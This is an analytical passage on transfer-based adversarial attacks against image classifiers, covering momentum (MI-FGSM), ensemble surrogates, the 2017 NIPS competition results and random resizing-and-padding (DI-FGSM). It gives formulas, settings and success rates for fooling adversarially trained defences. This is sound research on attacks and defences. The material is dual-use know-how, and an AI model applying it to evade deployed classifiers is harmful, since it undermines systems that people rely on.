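| IncRes-v2ens | 7.8 | 9.6 | 15.7 | 12.9 |

With Inc-v3 as the surrogate, success on Inc-v4 rose from 22.8% with I-FGSM to 48.8% with MI-FGSM. Across the twelve pairs of different normally trained models, the average rose from 24% to 52%, compared with 29% for FGSM. Momentum did not lower success on the surrogate, where both iterative attacks averaged 99.5%, and it needs no more gradient computations than I-FGSM. MI-FGSM also beat one-step FGSM, previously the best choice against an unseen model, on every target other than the surrogate.

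MI-FGSM transferred poorly to the adversarially trained models. From Inc-v3, it fooled the three models 15.1%, 15.2% and 7.8% of the time. Averaged over all four surrogates, its success rate was 17%, compared with 7% for I-FGSM and 11% for FGSM. Momentum more than doubled I-FGSM's rate on both normally and adversarially trained models. The relative gain was at least as large on the adversarially trained ones, but it started from a very low base. Dong and colleagues called the attack ineffective against these models at this stage and turned to attacking several surrogates together.

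In the tests by Tramèr and colleagues, the strongest transferred attack succeeded roughly 14%, 12% and 9% of the time on the same three models. MI-FGSM examples crafted on Inc-v3 did about as well. Those crafted on IncRes-v2 did better, at 26.1%, 20.9% and 15.7%, even though the images were probably easier to classify, since Dong and colleagues kept only those that all seven models classified correctly. An attack using momentum and a single surrogate model could thus exceed the strongest 2017 result, but not by enough to call the defence broken.

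IncRes-v2 was the strongest surrogate against IncRes-v2ens and nearly the strongest against Inc-v3ens4, even though both models had been trained on adversarial examples from an Inception-ResNet v2 during ensemble adversarial training. A defended model's earlier exposure to examples from a surrogate's architecture therefore does not explain which surrogates worked best.

Later groups repeated the test with their own images and a 101-layer ResNet in place of Res-152. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Enhanced Momentum*, found that momentum raised success on Inc-v4 from 20.3% to 44.5% with Inc-v3 as the surrogate, and gave 13.4%, 13.7% and 6.5% on the defended models. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks with Better Optimizer*, measured a rise from 27.5% to 54.3% for the same pair, and 13.9%, 13.3%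 and 6.5% on the defended models. The rates vary by several points with the sample of images, but momentum roughly doubled success on Inc-v4 in each test. Yin and colleagues also ran PGD, which transferred worse than I-FGSM in all twelve pairs of normally trained models, so a random start does not produce the gain that momentum does.

### Varying the decay factor, the steps and the budget

Dong and colleagues then varied one setting at a time, with Inc-v3 as the surrogate. As they raised μ from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1, success on each of the other three normally trained models rose to a single peak at around μ = 1 and then declined. This fits the formula's two limits: at μ = 0 the attack is I-FGSM, which uses only the latest gradient, and as μ grows it approaches FGSM, which uses only the first. On Inc-v4, I-FGSM reaches 22.8% and FGSM 28.2%, compared with 48.8% at μ = 1, where all gradients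 are weighted equally. An attacker with no access to the target could not tune μ this way, but the peak was in the same place for all three networks, which suggests that μ = 1 would also work well on other models.

The effect of the number of steps is less settled. As the number of steps rose from 1 to 10, MI-FGSM's success on other models stayed high while I-FGSM's fell, which Dong and colleagues took as evidence that momentum prevents overfitting to the surrogate. Yin and colleagues went up to 20 steps, also shrinking each step as they added more, and found that MI-FGSM's success on Inc-v4 fell too. When Zhang and colleagues kept the step size fixed, more steps improved transfer for both MI-FGSM and I-FGSM. A change in step size would be unlikely to reverse the trend if each extra step simply caused more overfitting.

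Dong and colleagues varied the perturbation budget ε from 1 to 40 with the step size fixed at 1, adding steps as ε grew. The success rate on Res-152 increased roughly linearly with ε for all three attacks, and most steeply for MI-FGSM, which can therefore reach a given success rate with a smaller ε than the other two.

Finally, they compared update directions by computing the cosine similarity between successive perturbations, averaged over 1,000 images, and found it higher for MI-FGSM than for I-FGSM. When every step changes each pixel value by the same amount, up or down, this similarity equals the share of values that move the same way in both steps minus the share that reverse. A similarity of 0.5 would mean that three quarters of the values kept their direction and one quarter reversed.

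### Better maxima, steadier steps or a bigger change

Dong and colleagues offer three explanations for the gain. One is that momentum helps the attack escape poor local maxima, where the loss is high for the surrogate but not for other models. When I-FGSM passes such a peak, the gradient reverses and the attack steps back towards it. In MI-FGSM, the accumulated gradient dampens this reversal, so the attack may continue to a region where the loss is high for other models too.

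This is plausible, but the experiments do not show it. Both attacks fool Inc-v3 on every image, so the success rate on the surrogate cannot show whether they reached different kinds of maximum. The paper cites the cosine similarity as evidence, but this bears on the second explanation, that a stable direction transfers better. It is weak evidence even for that, because at μ = 1 successive totals share every term but one, so their signs would agree more often whether or not this helped transfer. The measurement confirms that momentum stabilizes the direction, as the formula implies, but not that this stability is why the examples transfer.

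Their third explanation, given in a single sentence, is that stable directions make the L2 norm of the perturbation larger, which "may be helpful for the transferability". The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, whereas ε limits only the largest change. In the two-pixel example, both attacks stay within ε, but the L2 norm is 5.1 for I-FGSM and 6.8 for MI-FGSM.

The link between stability and size is exact when every step changes every value by α = ε/T and clipping plays no part. The squared length of the whole perturbation is the sum of the squared lengths of the steps plus twice the dot product of each pair of steps. If c is the average cosine similarity over all pairs, the root mean square change per pixel value is

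RMS change = ε · √((1 + (T − 1)c) / T)

With ε = 16 and ten steps, unrelated directions (c = 0) give an RMS change of 5.1. A similarity of 0.1 gives 7.0, a similarity of 0.5 gives 11.9, and only perfectly consistent steps reach 16. For this kind of attack, steadier directions and a larger perturbation are therefore equivalent, and a plot of cosine similarities cannot show which is the cause.

Dong and colleagues also ran versions of the attacks with a limit on the L2 norm, and these might seem to settle the matter. In place of the sign step, each step moves a distance of ε/T along the running total:

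xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · gₜ₊₁ / ‖gₜ₊₁‖₂

Momentum helped here as well. With Inc-v3 as the source model, success rose from 39.9% to 67.6% on Inc-v4 and from 10.9% to 33.9% on IncRes-v2ens. The attacks had the same limit, but their perturbations differed in size. Ten steps of length ε/10 add up to ε only if they all point the same way, so by the same formula as before, the attack whose direction varies more ends with the smaller perturbation. The rates are higher than in the main experiment partly because the limit is looser. It allows the same total change as altering every value by 16, but individual values can change by far more.

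### Attacks of equal size

To separate the effect of a perturbation's size from that of its direction, an experimenter has to compare I-FGSM and MI-FGSM at the same L2 norm and ε and see whether momentum still transfers better. *Measuring the Transferability of ℓ∞ Attacks by the ℓ2 Norm* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2021) came close to doing this. It compared seven optimisers, including plain gradient descent, momentum and Adam, at a budget of 16, using four surrogates and nine target models, three of them adversarially trained. It reports that in normal use the root-mean-square change per value is about 7 for PGD and about 12 for PGD with momentum, or 70% more. The formula gives the same figures for ten steps with similarities of 0.1 and 0.5.

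In the first comparison, every attack ran until the surrogate's loss reached the same fixed value. Momentum transferred slightly worse than plain gradient descent, and its perturbations were smaller. This counts against the idea that momentum finds better maxima, since an attack that did so should transfer better at an equal loss. The result is not decisive, because stopping at a fixed loss may cut off the later steps, in which MI-FGSM keeps enlarging the perturbation of an image that already fools the surrogate.

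Next they added a term to the loss that rewards distance from the original image, and again stopped at the same classification loss. Transfer rose for every optimiser and surrogate. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because they changed the perturbation size deliberately.

In the third experiment, Chen and colleagues stopped each attack once its RMS change to the image reached 15. For each surrogate, almost all the optimisers then fooled the nine target models at nearly the same average rate. The researchers concluded that the choice of optimiser hardly matters once the size of the perturbation is fixed, and that several methods had improved transfer partly by making more visible changes.

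Their conclusion may go further than the experiment supports. Fifteen is close to the maximum of 16, so almost every pixel value must be at or near its limit, and the attacks can differ in little except which values they raise and which they lower. Plain PGD normally stops at about 7 and momentum at about 12, so a tie at 15 does not show that they would tie at either size. Chen and colleagues also had to tune each attack's settings to reach 15, and Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that extra steps can help on their own. An average over nine targets could also hide a difference on the three adversarially trained ones.

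Size alone also doesn't explain why FGSM, which makes the largest changes, transfers less well than MI-FGSM. A transferable example probably needs both a large change and a good direction for each value. FGSM makes large changes but takes its directions from a single gradient at the original image. I-FGSM updates its directions but wastes much of the budget on reversals. MI-FGSM avoids most of the reversals while still using gradients from later points.

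Whether this counts as an improvement depends on what ε is meant to limit. If ε stands for how visible a change is, as Chen and colleagues argue, an attack with a larger L2 norm has an advantage that ε does not measure, and a fair comparison should report both the L∞ and L2 norms. If a defence is claimed to be robust to any change of up to 16 per pixel value, the L2 norm doesn't matter. MI-FGSM stays within that limit, so a model it fools does not have the claimed robustness.

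### Adaptive steps and stale gradients

Yin and colleagues replaced momentum with Adam, an optimiser that also accumulates the squares of the gradients and divides by their square root, so that values with small gradients move almost as far as those with large ones. They had to drop the sign function, because dividing by a positive number never changes a sign and the attack would have moved in the same directions as MI-FGSM. Adversarial examples made on Inc-v3 with their version fooled Inc-v4 60.7% of the time, six points more than MI-FGSM, and IncRes-v2ens 8.5% of the time, two points more. They attribute the gains to better convergence. In Chen and colleagues' equal-loss experiment, however, the Adam family had both the best transfer and the largest perturbations, so perturbation size could account for at least some of these gains too. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based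 Adaptive Matrix* (2025) added an adaptive step to eight momentum attacks, including MI-FGSM, and reported consistently higher success than the originals.

Wang, Lin and colleagues modified Nesterov's variant, which computes each gradient a little way ahead along the running total, to look ahead along the previous step's gradient instead. Success on Inc-v4 rose from 51.9% to 60.2%. They concluded that the running total contains too much old information to be the best direction for looking ahead, which complicates the idea that stability is good in itself. When they averaged the gradients at 11 points along the more recent direction and accumulated the averages, success reached 72.7%, but each step required 11 gradient computations. All of these attacks keep μ = 1 for the step itself, so old gradients still seem useful for deciding which way to move. The extra points probably make the gradient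 less noisy, though we cannot rule out from success rates alone that the perturbations also grew.

### Other accounts of the gain

*Task-generalizable Adversarial Attack based on Perceptual Metric* (2018) locates the cause inside the network. It reports that I-FGSM can reduce a model's accuracy to zero while barely changing its internal representation of the image, and that momentum keeps this internal change large. An adversarial example that disturbs earlier processing could plausibly disrupt other networks too, because it would depend less on the details of one model's last layers. This explanation may be compatible with the one based on perturbation size, since a larger change to the image would tend to cause a larger change inside the network.

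Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020) give a more formal account in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability*. They treat the change to each pixel value as a player in a cooperative game. The payoff of a set of changes is the highest wrong-class logit minus the true-class logit when only those changes are present. The Shapley value, a standard rule for dividing a joint payoff, gives each change its share. The interaction between two changes is how much the presence of one alters the other's share. Large positive interactions mean that the perturbation works only as a finely coordinated whole, which they take as a sign of overfitting to the surrogate.

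Their experiments matter for the dispute over perturbation size because every attack stopped at the same L2 norm. Between ResNets and DenseNets, these perturbations still transferred to different degrees, and those with larger interactions transferred worse, so something other than the L2 norm affects transfer. But they produced the perturbations by varying the settings of an attack without momentum, so the experiments do not show that momentum's gain comes from the same source.

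Wang, Ren and colleagues offer a proof that a modified momentum attack has a lower average interaction than an ordinary multi-step attack. They wrote that the original momentum attack could not be compared fairly, because its perturbations have a different magnitude and interactions are sensitive to magnitude. They removed the sign function and the L1 normalisation and set μ to (t − 1)/t with a weight of 1/t on the new gradient, so the accumulated gradient is the average of all gradients so far. Over three updates, the first gradient contributes 1.83 times to the perturbation, the second 0.83 times and the third 0.33 times, whereas an ordinary multi-step attack counts each once. This moves the perturbation towards that of the one-step attack, which they show in another proposition has smaller interactions than the multi-step attack. *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting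 Adversarial Transferability* (2022) extends the argument to eleven other methods, also without the sign and clip operations.

The proof leaves out the sign step, through which MI-FGSM makes its perturbations larger in practice. It therefore separates two possible benefits of momentum but does not show how much either contributes to the measured gain. Small interactions also cannot be sufficient for transfer. If they were, FGSM should have done at least as well as MI-FGSM, but it did worse on all 24 pairs of surrogate and unseen target that Dong and colleagues tested.

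## Attacking several models at once, and the 2017 competition entry

MI-FGSM examples made on a single surrogate fooled the three defended models 17% of the time on average. To improve on this, Dong and colleagues attacked several surrogates at once. They reasoned that an image that fools several models may have moved in a direction that fools such models in general, so it is more likely to fool another. Earlier researchers had attacked the averaged predictions of several networks, and Dong and colleagues compared that method with two others.

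### Where to combine the surrogates

Suppose the attacker has K surrogates and gives surrogate k a nonnegative weight wₖ, with the weights adding up to 1. The attacker needs a single loss to maximize, and can combine the surrogates at any of three points when calculating it.

Combining the logits means averaging the raw scores and then computing one softmax and one loss:

l(x) = Σₖ wₖ lₖ(x), J(x, y) = −log of the probability that softmax(l(x)) gives to y

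Combining the predictions means averaging the probabilities after each surrogate's own softmax:

p(x) = Σₖ wₖ pₖ(x), J(x, y) = −log of the probability that p(x) gives to y

Combining the losses means finishing each surrogate's calculation separately and averaging the results:

J(x, y) = Σₖ wₖ Jₖ(x, y)

The rest of MI-FGSM stays the same, but computation grows with the number of surrogates because each step requires a gradient through every network.

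Dong and colleagues preferred the logits because they "capture the logarithm relationships between the probability predictions". A logit is the logarithm of a probability plus a constant shared by all categories. Averaging logits is therefore equivalent to raising each surrogate's probabilities to the power of its weight, multiplying them across surrogates, and rescaling the results to sum to 1. A surrogate that gives the true label a probability near zero can bring the fused probability close to zero, whereas in an ordinary average of probabilities it can lower the result by no more than its own weight.

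A small example, with numbers chosen so that the methods give different results, shows how much this can matter. It has two categories and two equally weighted surrogates. Surrogate A gives the true label a probability of 0.9, while surrogate B already misclassifies the image and gives the true label 0.05. With two categories, each surrogate's output probabilities depend only on its margin, which is the true label's logit minus the other logit. Raising the first pixel value by one unit lowers A's margin by 3 and raises B's by 1. Raising the second by one unit lowers A's margin by 2 and raises B's by 3.

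The attack's interest in each surrogate is the amount by which the combined loss rises when that surrogate's margin falls by one unit. Differentiating the three losses gives

logits: wₖ(1 − p), where p is the fused probability, here 0.41

predictions: wₖ pₖ(1 − pₖ) / p, where p is the average probability, here 0.475

losses: wₖ(1 − pₖ)

The gradients follow from these weights:

| Combined | Weight on A | Weight on B | Gradient, value 1 | Gradient, value 2 | Signed step |
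|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logits | 0.296 | 0.296 | +0.592 | −0.296 | up, down |
| Predictions | 0.095 | 0.050 | +0.234 | +0.039 | up, up |
| Losses | 0.050 | 0.475 | −0.325 | −1.325 | down, down |

The same two surrogates produce three different steps. Combining the losses puts almost ten times as much weight on B, which is already wrong, and the resulting step makes A more confident in the true label. Combining the predictions puts more weight on A, and its step undoes some of the damage to B. Combining the logits lowers both margins, A's by 1 and B's by 2.

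Combining losses generally concentrates an attack on the surrogates it already fools, because 1 − pₖ is close to 1 for a fooled model and close to 0 for a confident one. Combining predictions also neglects a very confident surrogate, since pₖ(1 − pₖ) is tiny when pₖ is 0.999. Combining logits pushes on every surrogate in proportion to its weight, however confident it is, but it can fool the fused model without fooling every surrogate. If A's margin is 5 and B's is −15, the average is −5 and the fused model is thoroughly fooled, while A still gives the true label a probability above 99%.

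### The comparison on normally trained models

Dong and colleagues tested the three methods by attacking three of the four normally trained models with equal weights and measuring success on the fourth. The budget was 16 and the iterative attacks took ten steps. The success rates on the held-out model, in percent, were:

| Held-out model | I-FGSM, logits | MI-FGSM, logits | MI-FGSM, predictions | MI-FGSM, losses |
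|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inc-v3 | 72.1 | 87.9 | 83.3 | 81.9 |
| Inc-v4 | 61.0 | 81.2 | 77.4 | 72.5 |
| IncRes-v2 | 54.4 | 76.5 | 73.9 | 70.8 |
| Res-152 | 43.5 | 69.6 | 67.0 | 65.2 |

Combining the logits gave the highest success rate on every held-out model, whether the attack used FGSM, I-FGSM or momentum. It usually did best on the surrogates too, although combining the predictions was better by a fraction of a percentage point when Res-152 was held out.

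The choice of ensemble method still has the smallest effect here. Averaged over the four held-out models, MI-FGSM succeeded 78.8% of the time with combined logits and 72.6% with combined losses, a gap of six points. Adding momentum to I-FGSM raised success by 21 points. Using three surrogates instead of the best single one raised MI-FGSM's success by 18 to 22 points, depending on the target. On Inc-v3, for example, it rose from 69.8% to 87.9%.

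Combining the models' predictions beat combining their losses in eleven of the twelve comparisons, by a few points at most. But Kurakin and colleagues report that the FatFingers team in the 2017 competition got better results from combining losses than from combining probabilities. The team was making targeted attacks, which succeed only if the model gives one particular wrong label. They attributed the result to the difficulty of optimising a logarithm in which the surrogates' parameters are coupled.

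The weights above suggest another reason for the disagreement. A targeted attack lowers the loss for its target label, so pₖ becomes the probability of that label and is near 0 for a surrogate that resists. Combining losses then gives that surrogate nearly full weight, while combining predictions gives it almost none. In an untargeted attack, pₖ is near 1 for a resisting surrogate, so combining losses also gives it almost no weight.

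Two teams also found it useful to stop attacking surrogates that were already fooled. FatFingers left a model out of a step once its loss was small enough. Sangxia Huang, who finished second in both attack tracks, saw little benefit in keeping undefended networks in the later steps after the attack had fooled them, since adversarially trained ones needed more steps. Both teams spent their computation on the surrogates not yet fooled, which combining losses does not do in an untargeted attack.

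### The defended models held out

For the defended models, Dong and colleagues put all seven networks into one pool. They held out one defended model at a time and attacked the other six, with logits fused at equal weights, ε = 16, μ = 1 and 20 steps. In the table below, each cell gives the success rate from the best single normally trained surrogate in their earlier experiment, followed by the rate from the six surrogates together:

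| Held-out model | FGSM | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inc-v3ens3 | 14.6 → 15.4 | 9.3 → 18.6 | 26.1 → 37.6 |
| Inc-v3ens4 | 13.2 → 15.0 | 8.9 → 18.7 | 21.7 → 40.3 |
| IncRes-v2ens | 7.5 → 6.4 | 6.2 → 9.9 | 15.7 → 23.3 |

The comparison is imperfect because the iterative attacks on single surrogates took ten steps, but it still shows that MI-FGSM with six surrogates was a much stronger test of the defence than any before it. In the original evaluation, no transferred attack had succeeded more than about 14% of the time on any of these models. Xie and colleagues later repeated the test at a budget of 15. Their success rates for MI-FGSM (22.8%, 26.1% and 15.8%) were lower, but again well above those for I-FGSM.

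Under the looser L2 limit, the rates for the momentum attack rose to between 56% and 67%.

Based on the main test, Dong and colleagues claimed to be "the first to show" that models with ensemble adversarial training are vulnerable to black-box attacks. These models were still less vulnerable than undefended ones. At least 60% of the examples failed against each defended model, while the same attack on three surrogates fooled held-out undefended models 70% to 88% of the time. But the defence's failure rate roughly triples when the attacker changes optimiser and adds surrogates, so it cannot be called robust to transfer attacks in general.

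### Why the original evaluation missed this

The FGSM results explain much of the apparent conflict between this result and the finding by Tramèr and colleagues that attacking their three held-out networks together was no stronger than attacking them one at a time. The strongest transferred attacks in Tramèr and colleagues' tests were FGSM attacks. In Dong and colleagues' test, FGSM gained almost nothing from six surrogates and even lost a point on IncRes-v2ens. Its single step along the fused gradient fooled the ensemble itself only 33% to 36% of the time, compared with more than 99% for the iterative attacks, so it had little to gain from more surrogates.

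The iterative attacks did gain, with I-FGSM's success rate roughly doubling on the two Inception v3 models to slightly above FGSM's. Tramèr and colleagues would probably have seen a smaller gain with three undefended surrogates. They also reported only the strongest attack for each model, so an improvement in a weak attack would not have shown up.

The two tests also used different surrogates. Tramèr and colleagues used held-out undefended networks, whereas two of Dong and colleagues' six surrogates had been trained with ensemble adversarial training. An attacker who has such models knows what kind of defence the target uses. The advantage is greater still for Inc-v3ens3 and Inc-v3ens4, because they differ only by one source model. The test therefore falls short of Dong and colleagues' aim of attacking a model "without knowing its architecture and parameters".

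It does fit the threat model that Tramèr and colleagues defined, in which the attacker knows the target's architecture and training procedure. With enough computing power, such an attacker could train a similar defended network and use it as a surrogate. The objection limits what we can infer from the 40% figure about an attacker who knows nothing of the defence, but the figure still counts against the defence's own claim.

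Tramèr and colleagues reported, without giving a figure, that Inc-v3ens3 was not vulnerable to examples made on Inc-v3ens4. This bears on how much the defended surrogates contributed, because it means that even a near-copy of the target was a poor surrogate on its own with the attacks of the time.

The other comes from Yerkebulan Berdibekov, who came fourth in the defence track of the 2017 competition. He attacked seven undefended networks together with a modified Carlini-Wagner attack, which finds a perturbation by optimisation instead of signed steps, and capped the change at 16. He did not use the defended models to make these examples. Inc-v3ens3 misclassified 38.1% of them and IncRes-v2ens 23.8%, compared with 15.6% and 10.6% when he attacked Inc-v3 alone. The seven-network rates are almost the same as Dong and colleagues' 37.6% and 23.3%.

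The match is partly luck. Berdibekov's percentages are all multiples of 0.625, so he probably used 160 images, and each figure could be off by about seven points. He also used different images and a different attack. Still, his test suggests that enough undefended surrogates and a strong optimiser can fool these models fairly often without knowledge of the defence. Dong and colleagues didn't run their own attack on the four normally trained models alone, which would have shown how much the two defended surrogates added.

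Adding defended models also makes the attack less effective against undefended ones. In Berdibekov's tests, the held-out Inc-v4 misclassified 80.6% of the examples made with the seven undefended networks. That rate fell to 62.5% with an ensemble of five undefended and four defended networks, and to 21.9% with the four defended networks alone. Perturbations that work on defended models seem to differ from those that work on ordinary ones, so an attacker with a fixed budget has to compromise between them.

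Most winning attacks in the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge nevertheless transferred PGD examples from large ensembles of adversarially trained models, according to *Guessing Smart* (2018). The paper, whose method came second in the targeted track, bases this on correspondence with other entrants. Attackers in the contest could also query their targets. Most of the winning defences still used a variation of ensemble adversarial training.

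### The competition and the winning attack

The 2017 NIPS competition had separate tracks for untargeted attacks, targeted attacks and defences. Participants submitted programs, and the organisers ran every attack against every defence. An attack program received images in batches of 100, along with a budget ε between 4 and 16 for each batch. It had 500 seconds to return the altered images, and the organisers then clipped any change that exceeded ε. The attack could not query the defences.

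The final round, which closed on 1 October 2017, used 5,000 images that participants had never seen. Each untargeted attack a received the score

(1 / (|D| · N)) · Σ over defences d, Σ over images k of [d(a(xₖ)) ≠ yₖ]

where D is the set of defences, N is the number of images and the bracket equals 1 when the defence gives a wrong label. The score is thus an average success rate over all defences, strong and weak.

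Dong and colleagues won both attack tracks. Their untargeted entry ran MI-FGSM for ten steps with μ = 1 on the fused logits of eight surrogates. Seven were the four normally trained and three defended models from their experiments, each weighted 1/7.25 (about 0.138). The eighth was Inc-v3adv, weighted 0.25/7.25 (about 0.034). The competition report lists a 101-layer ResNet where Dong and colleagues name Res-152. The entry typically took 423 of the 500 seconds allowed per batch, so the time limit probably ruled out the 20 steps they used in their hold-out test.

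The winning entry scored 78.2%, with 410,363 successes out of 525,000 attempts. Huang's entry came second with 77.7% and used no momentum. It averaged the surrogates' losses over small random distortions of the image, such as rotations and changes of scale. In his own test at ε = 16, Huang left Inc-v3ens3 and Inc-v3ens4 out of his surrogates and still fooled them 62.8% and 58.1% of the time, though his surrogates included IncRes-v2ens and Inc-v3adv. The winning entry combined good methods, but its narrow margin is only weak evidence that momentum was decisive.

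A score of 78.2% is also much higher than any success rate on the held-out defended models, even though the competition used smaller budgets on average. Part of the reason is that attackers already knew a lot about many of the defences. Tramèr and colleagues report that a majority of the final submissions built on IncRes-v2ens, which they had released, and the winning attack used that network as one of its surrogates. According to the official results that Xie and colleagues list, the attack fooled IncRes-v2ens 93.0% of the time, Inc-v3adv 94.4% and Inc-v3 97.3%, all of which count as white-box successes.

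The role of direct access is clearer in the targeted track. Dong and colleagues saw no transfer in their targeted attacks, so their entry attacked networks they expected defenders to use. It won with 40.2%. In a hold-out test with ε = 48, three times the usual budget, their targeted attack reached 11% to 18% on normally trained models but less than 1% on every defended model.

### Three defences that resisted it

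The defences at the top of the table altered the image before a classifier saw it. Later attack papers used these three as test cases:

| Place and team | Average accuracy over all attacks | Accuracy against the most damaging attack | Success of the winning attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, TSAIL | 95.3 | 11.8 | 13.6 |
| 2, iyswim | 92.4 | 25.2 | 43.2 |
| 3, Anil Thomas | 91.5 | 26.7 | 43.9 |

The team behind the winning attack also built the winning defence, a high-level representation guided denoiser. This network estimates the adversarial noise and subtracts it, and is trained so that a classifier's internal features for the cleaned image match those for the original. According to *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017), the team trained one denoiser for each of four classifiers, two of them ensemble-adversarially trained, on 14 kinds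 of attack at ε = 16, and averaged the four classifiers' logits.

The second-placed defence, by Xie and several of his later co-authors, randomly resizes the image to between 310 and 330 pixels, pads it randomly with zeros to 331 by 331, and passes it to IncRes-v2ens. It repeats this for 30 random patterns, flipping the image half the time, and averages the predictions.

The third-placed defence, by Anil Thomas, applies a series of transformations to the image before classifying it, including JPEG compression, rotation, shifting and zooming.

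The winning attack succeeded 13.6% of the time against the denoiser, its lowest rate against any defence. Despite its high average accuracy, the denoiser was seriously weak against another entry, which cut its accuracy to 11.8%. The second-placed defence allows a more direct comparison because its classifier, IncRes-v2ens, was one of the winning attack's own surrogates. The attack fooled this network 93.0% of the time when it received the altered image directly, and 43.2% of the time when the defence resized and padded the image first, so more than half of the attack's success depended on the exact position of the pixels.

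## Input diversity: random resizing and padding at each step

The defence that finished second in the 2017 competition worked because iterative adversarial examples often fail after a small change in the image's size or position. In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017) enlarged 500 adversarial images from 330 to 331 pixels a side and ran the same network on them again. The enlargement raised Inc-v3's accuracy on Carlini-Wagner examples from 2.6% to 97.8%. On FGSM examples with a budget of 10, accuracy rose only from 36.4% to 51.0%.

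Overfitting to the surrogate may not be the only reason for this. The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for a small perturbation, so its examples may lie so close to a class boundary that almost any disturbance makes them fail. Still, the result suggested a remedy, which Xie and colleagues published in 2018. The attacker randomly resizes and pads the image at each step, so that the perturbation has to work at many sizes and positions.

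### The transformation and the update

At each step of the attack, the attacker transforms the current image with probability p and leaves it alone with probability 1 − p. To transform it, the attacker resizes the 299-pixel image to a random size s between 299 and 329 pixels a side, then adds zeros around it to make a 330-pixel square, with the image at a random position inside. An image of size s fits in 331 − s positions along each axis, so the number of possible patterns is

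Σ (331 − s)², summed over s from 299 to 329, = 11,439

The attack, DI-FGSM, is I-FGSM with the gradient taken through this transformation T:

xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(T(xₜ; p), y)))

The attacker needs the gradient for the original 299-pixel image, not for the enlarged copy. Resizing by interpolation and padding with zeros are both linear operations, so the copy can be written as z = Rx for some matrix R, and the chain rule gives

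∇ₓJ = Rᵀ∇_zJ

The gradient for each original pixel value is therefore a weighted sum of the gradients at the enlarged pixels that value contributed to, and the gradients at the padding have no effect. The attacker then updates the 299-pixel image and discards the resized, padded copy, so the budget ε still applies to the image the target receives.

MI-DI-FGSM puts the same gradient into the running total used for momentum:

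gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓJ(T(xₜ; p), y) / ‖∇ₓJ(T(xₜ; p), y)‖₁

Two settings now distinguish the four iterative attacks:

| | μ = 0 | μ > 0 |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0 | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM |
| p > 0 | DI-FGSM | MI-DI-FGSM |

With p = 0 and a single step of size ε, all of these attacks reduce to FGSM. Input diversity adds little computation because each step still needs only one gradient, computed on an image with at most about a fifth more pixels.

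### One random copy or an average over many

The method resembles expectation over transformation (EOT), which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, developed to make adversarial objects that work in the physical world. They 3D-printed a turtle that Inception v3 classified as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs taken from different viewpoints. EOT looks for the image x′ that solves

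maximise the average over transformations t of [log P(y_target | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x))]

where d measures how different the two transformed images look and λ sets how much that difference counts. The attacker estimates the average by sampling transformations at every step. For 3D objects, Athalye and colleagues averaged the loss over 40 renderings at a time, at least eight of them new. The software library *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) likewise implements EOT as an average of gradients over a chosen number of random transformations.

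Xie and colleagues list three differences between their attack and EOT. Their attack targets unseen models, whereas EOT assumes full access to the classifier. It is meant to reduce overfitting to the surrogate, whereas EOT aims at robustness to the transformations themselves. Unlike EOT, it also does not average over transformations within a step.

That last difference matters because of the sign function. Suppose the gradient for one pixel value is +0.9 under a quarter of the patterns and −0.1 under the rest. The average is +0.15, so an attacker who averages before taking the sign raises the value. DI-FGSM uses one random pattern per step and lowers the value three times out of four. MI-DI-FGSM is closer to EOT than DI-FGSM is, because with momentum at μ = 1 the running total adds up gradients from different patterns before the attacker takes the sign.

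### Results from one surrogate

Xie and colleagues kept the setup of their FGSM and I-FGSM tests (5,000 images, ε = 15, steps of 1) and set p = 0.5 and μ = 1. Their formula for the number of steps gives 18.75, so about nine steps in each run used a transformed image. The table shows average success rates over all four normally trained surrogates, followed by the rates on each defended model with Res-152 as the surrogate, all in percent:

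| Attack | Other normally trained models | Defended models | Res-152 to Inc-v3ens3 | Res-152 to Inc-v3ens4 | Res-152 to IncRes-v2ens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 24 | 7 | 12.4 | 11.0 | 6.0 |
| I-FGSM | 16 | 3 | 5.4 | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| DI-FGSM | 37 | 7 | 13.0 | 11.1 | 6.9 |
| MI-FGSM | 41 | 11 | 18.2 | 15.2 | 9.0 |
| MI-DI-FGSM | 65 | 18 | 35.2 | 29.4 | 19.0 |

Random resizing and padding more than doubled I-FGSM's success rate on other normally trained models and doubled it on the defended ones. The resulting attack, DI-FGSM, still did no better than one-step FGSM against the defended models. Combining it with momentum worked much better. On the normally trained models, resizing and padding alone added 21 points, momentum alone added 26, and the two together added 50. The combined gain is close to the sum of the separate gains, which fits Xie and colleagues' view that the two methods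 reduce overfitting in different ways.

The attacks remained almost as successful on the surrogate, where MI-DI-FGSM averaged 99%. The transformations also improve transfer without signed steps. When Xie and colleagues added them to the Carlini-Wagner attack and tested it on 1,000 images, the success rate on Inc-v4 of adversarial examples made on Inc-v3 rose from 5.7% to 16.8%.

MI-DI-FGSM examples made on an Inc-v3 surrogate fooled the three defended models 14.3%, 14.0% and 7.0% of the time, less than half the rates for examples made on Res-152.

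### Results from six surrogates

Xie and colleagues then repeated the hold-out test, attacking six of the seven networks through their equally weighted logits and measuring success on the seventh:

| Held-out model | I-FGSM | DI-FGSM | MI-FGSM | MI-DI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four normally trained models, average | 34.7 | 63.4 | 64.4 | 78.2 |
| Inc-v3ens3 | 12.9 | 36.3 | 22.8 | 44.6 |
| Inc-v3ens4 | 15.1 | 35.0 | 26.1 | 44.5 |
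| IncRes-v2ens | 8.8 | 30.4 | 15.8 | 39.4 |

MI-DI-FGSM roughly doubled MI-FGSM's success rate on the defended models. Resizing and padding helped more than momentum against these models, although momentum had helped more with a single surrogate. As in the earlier hold-out test, two of the six surrogates were themselves defended models.

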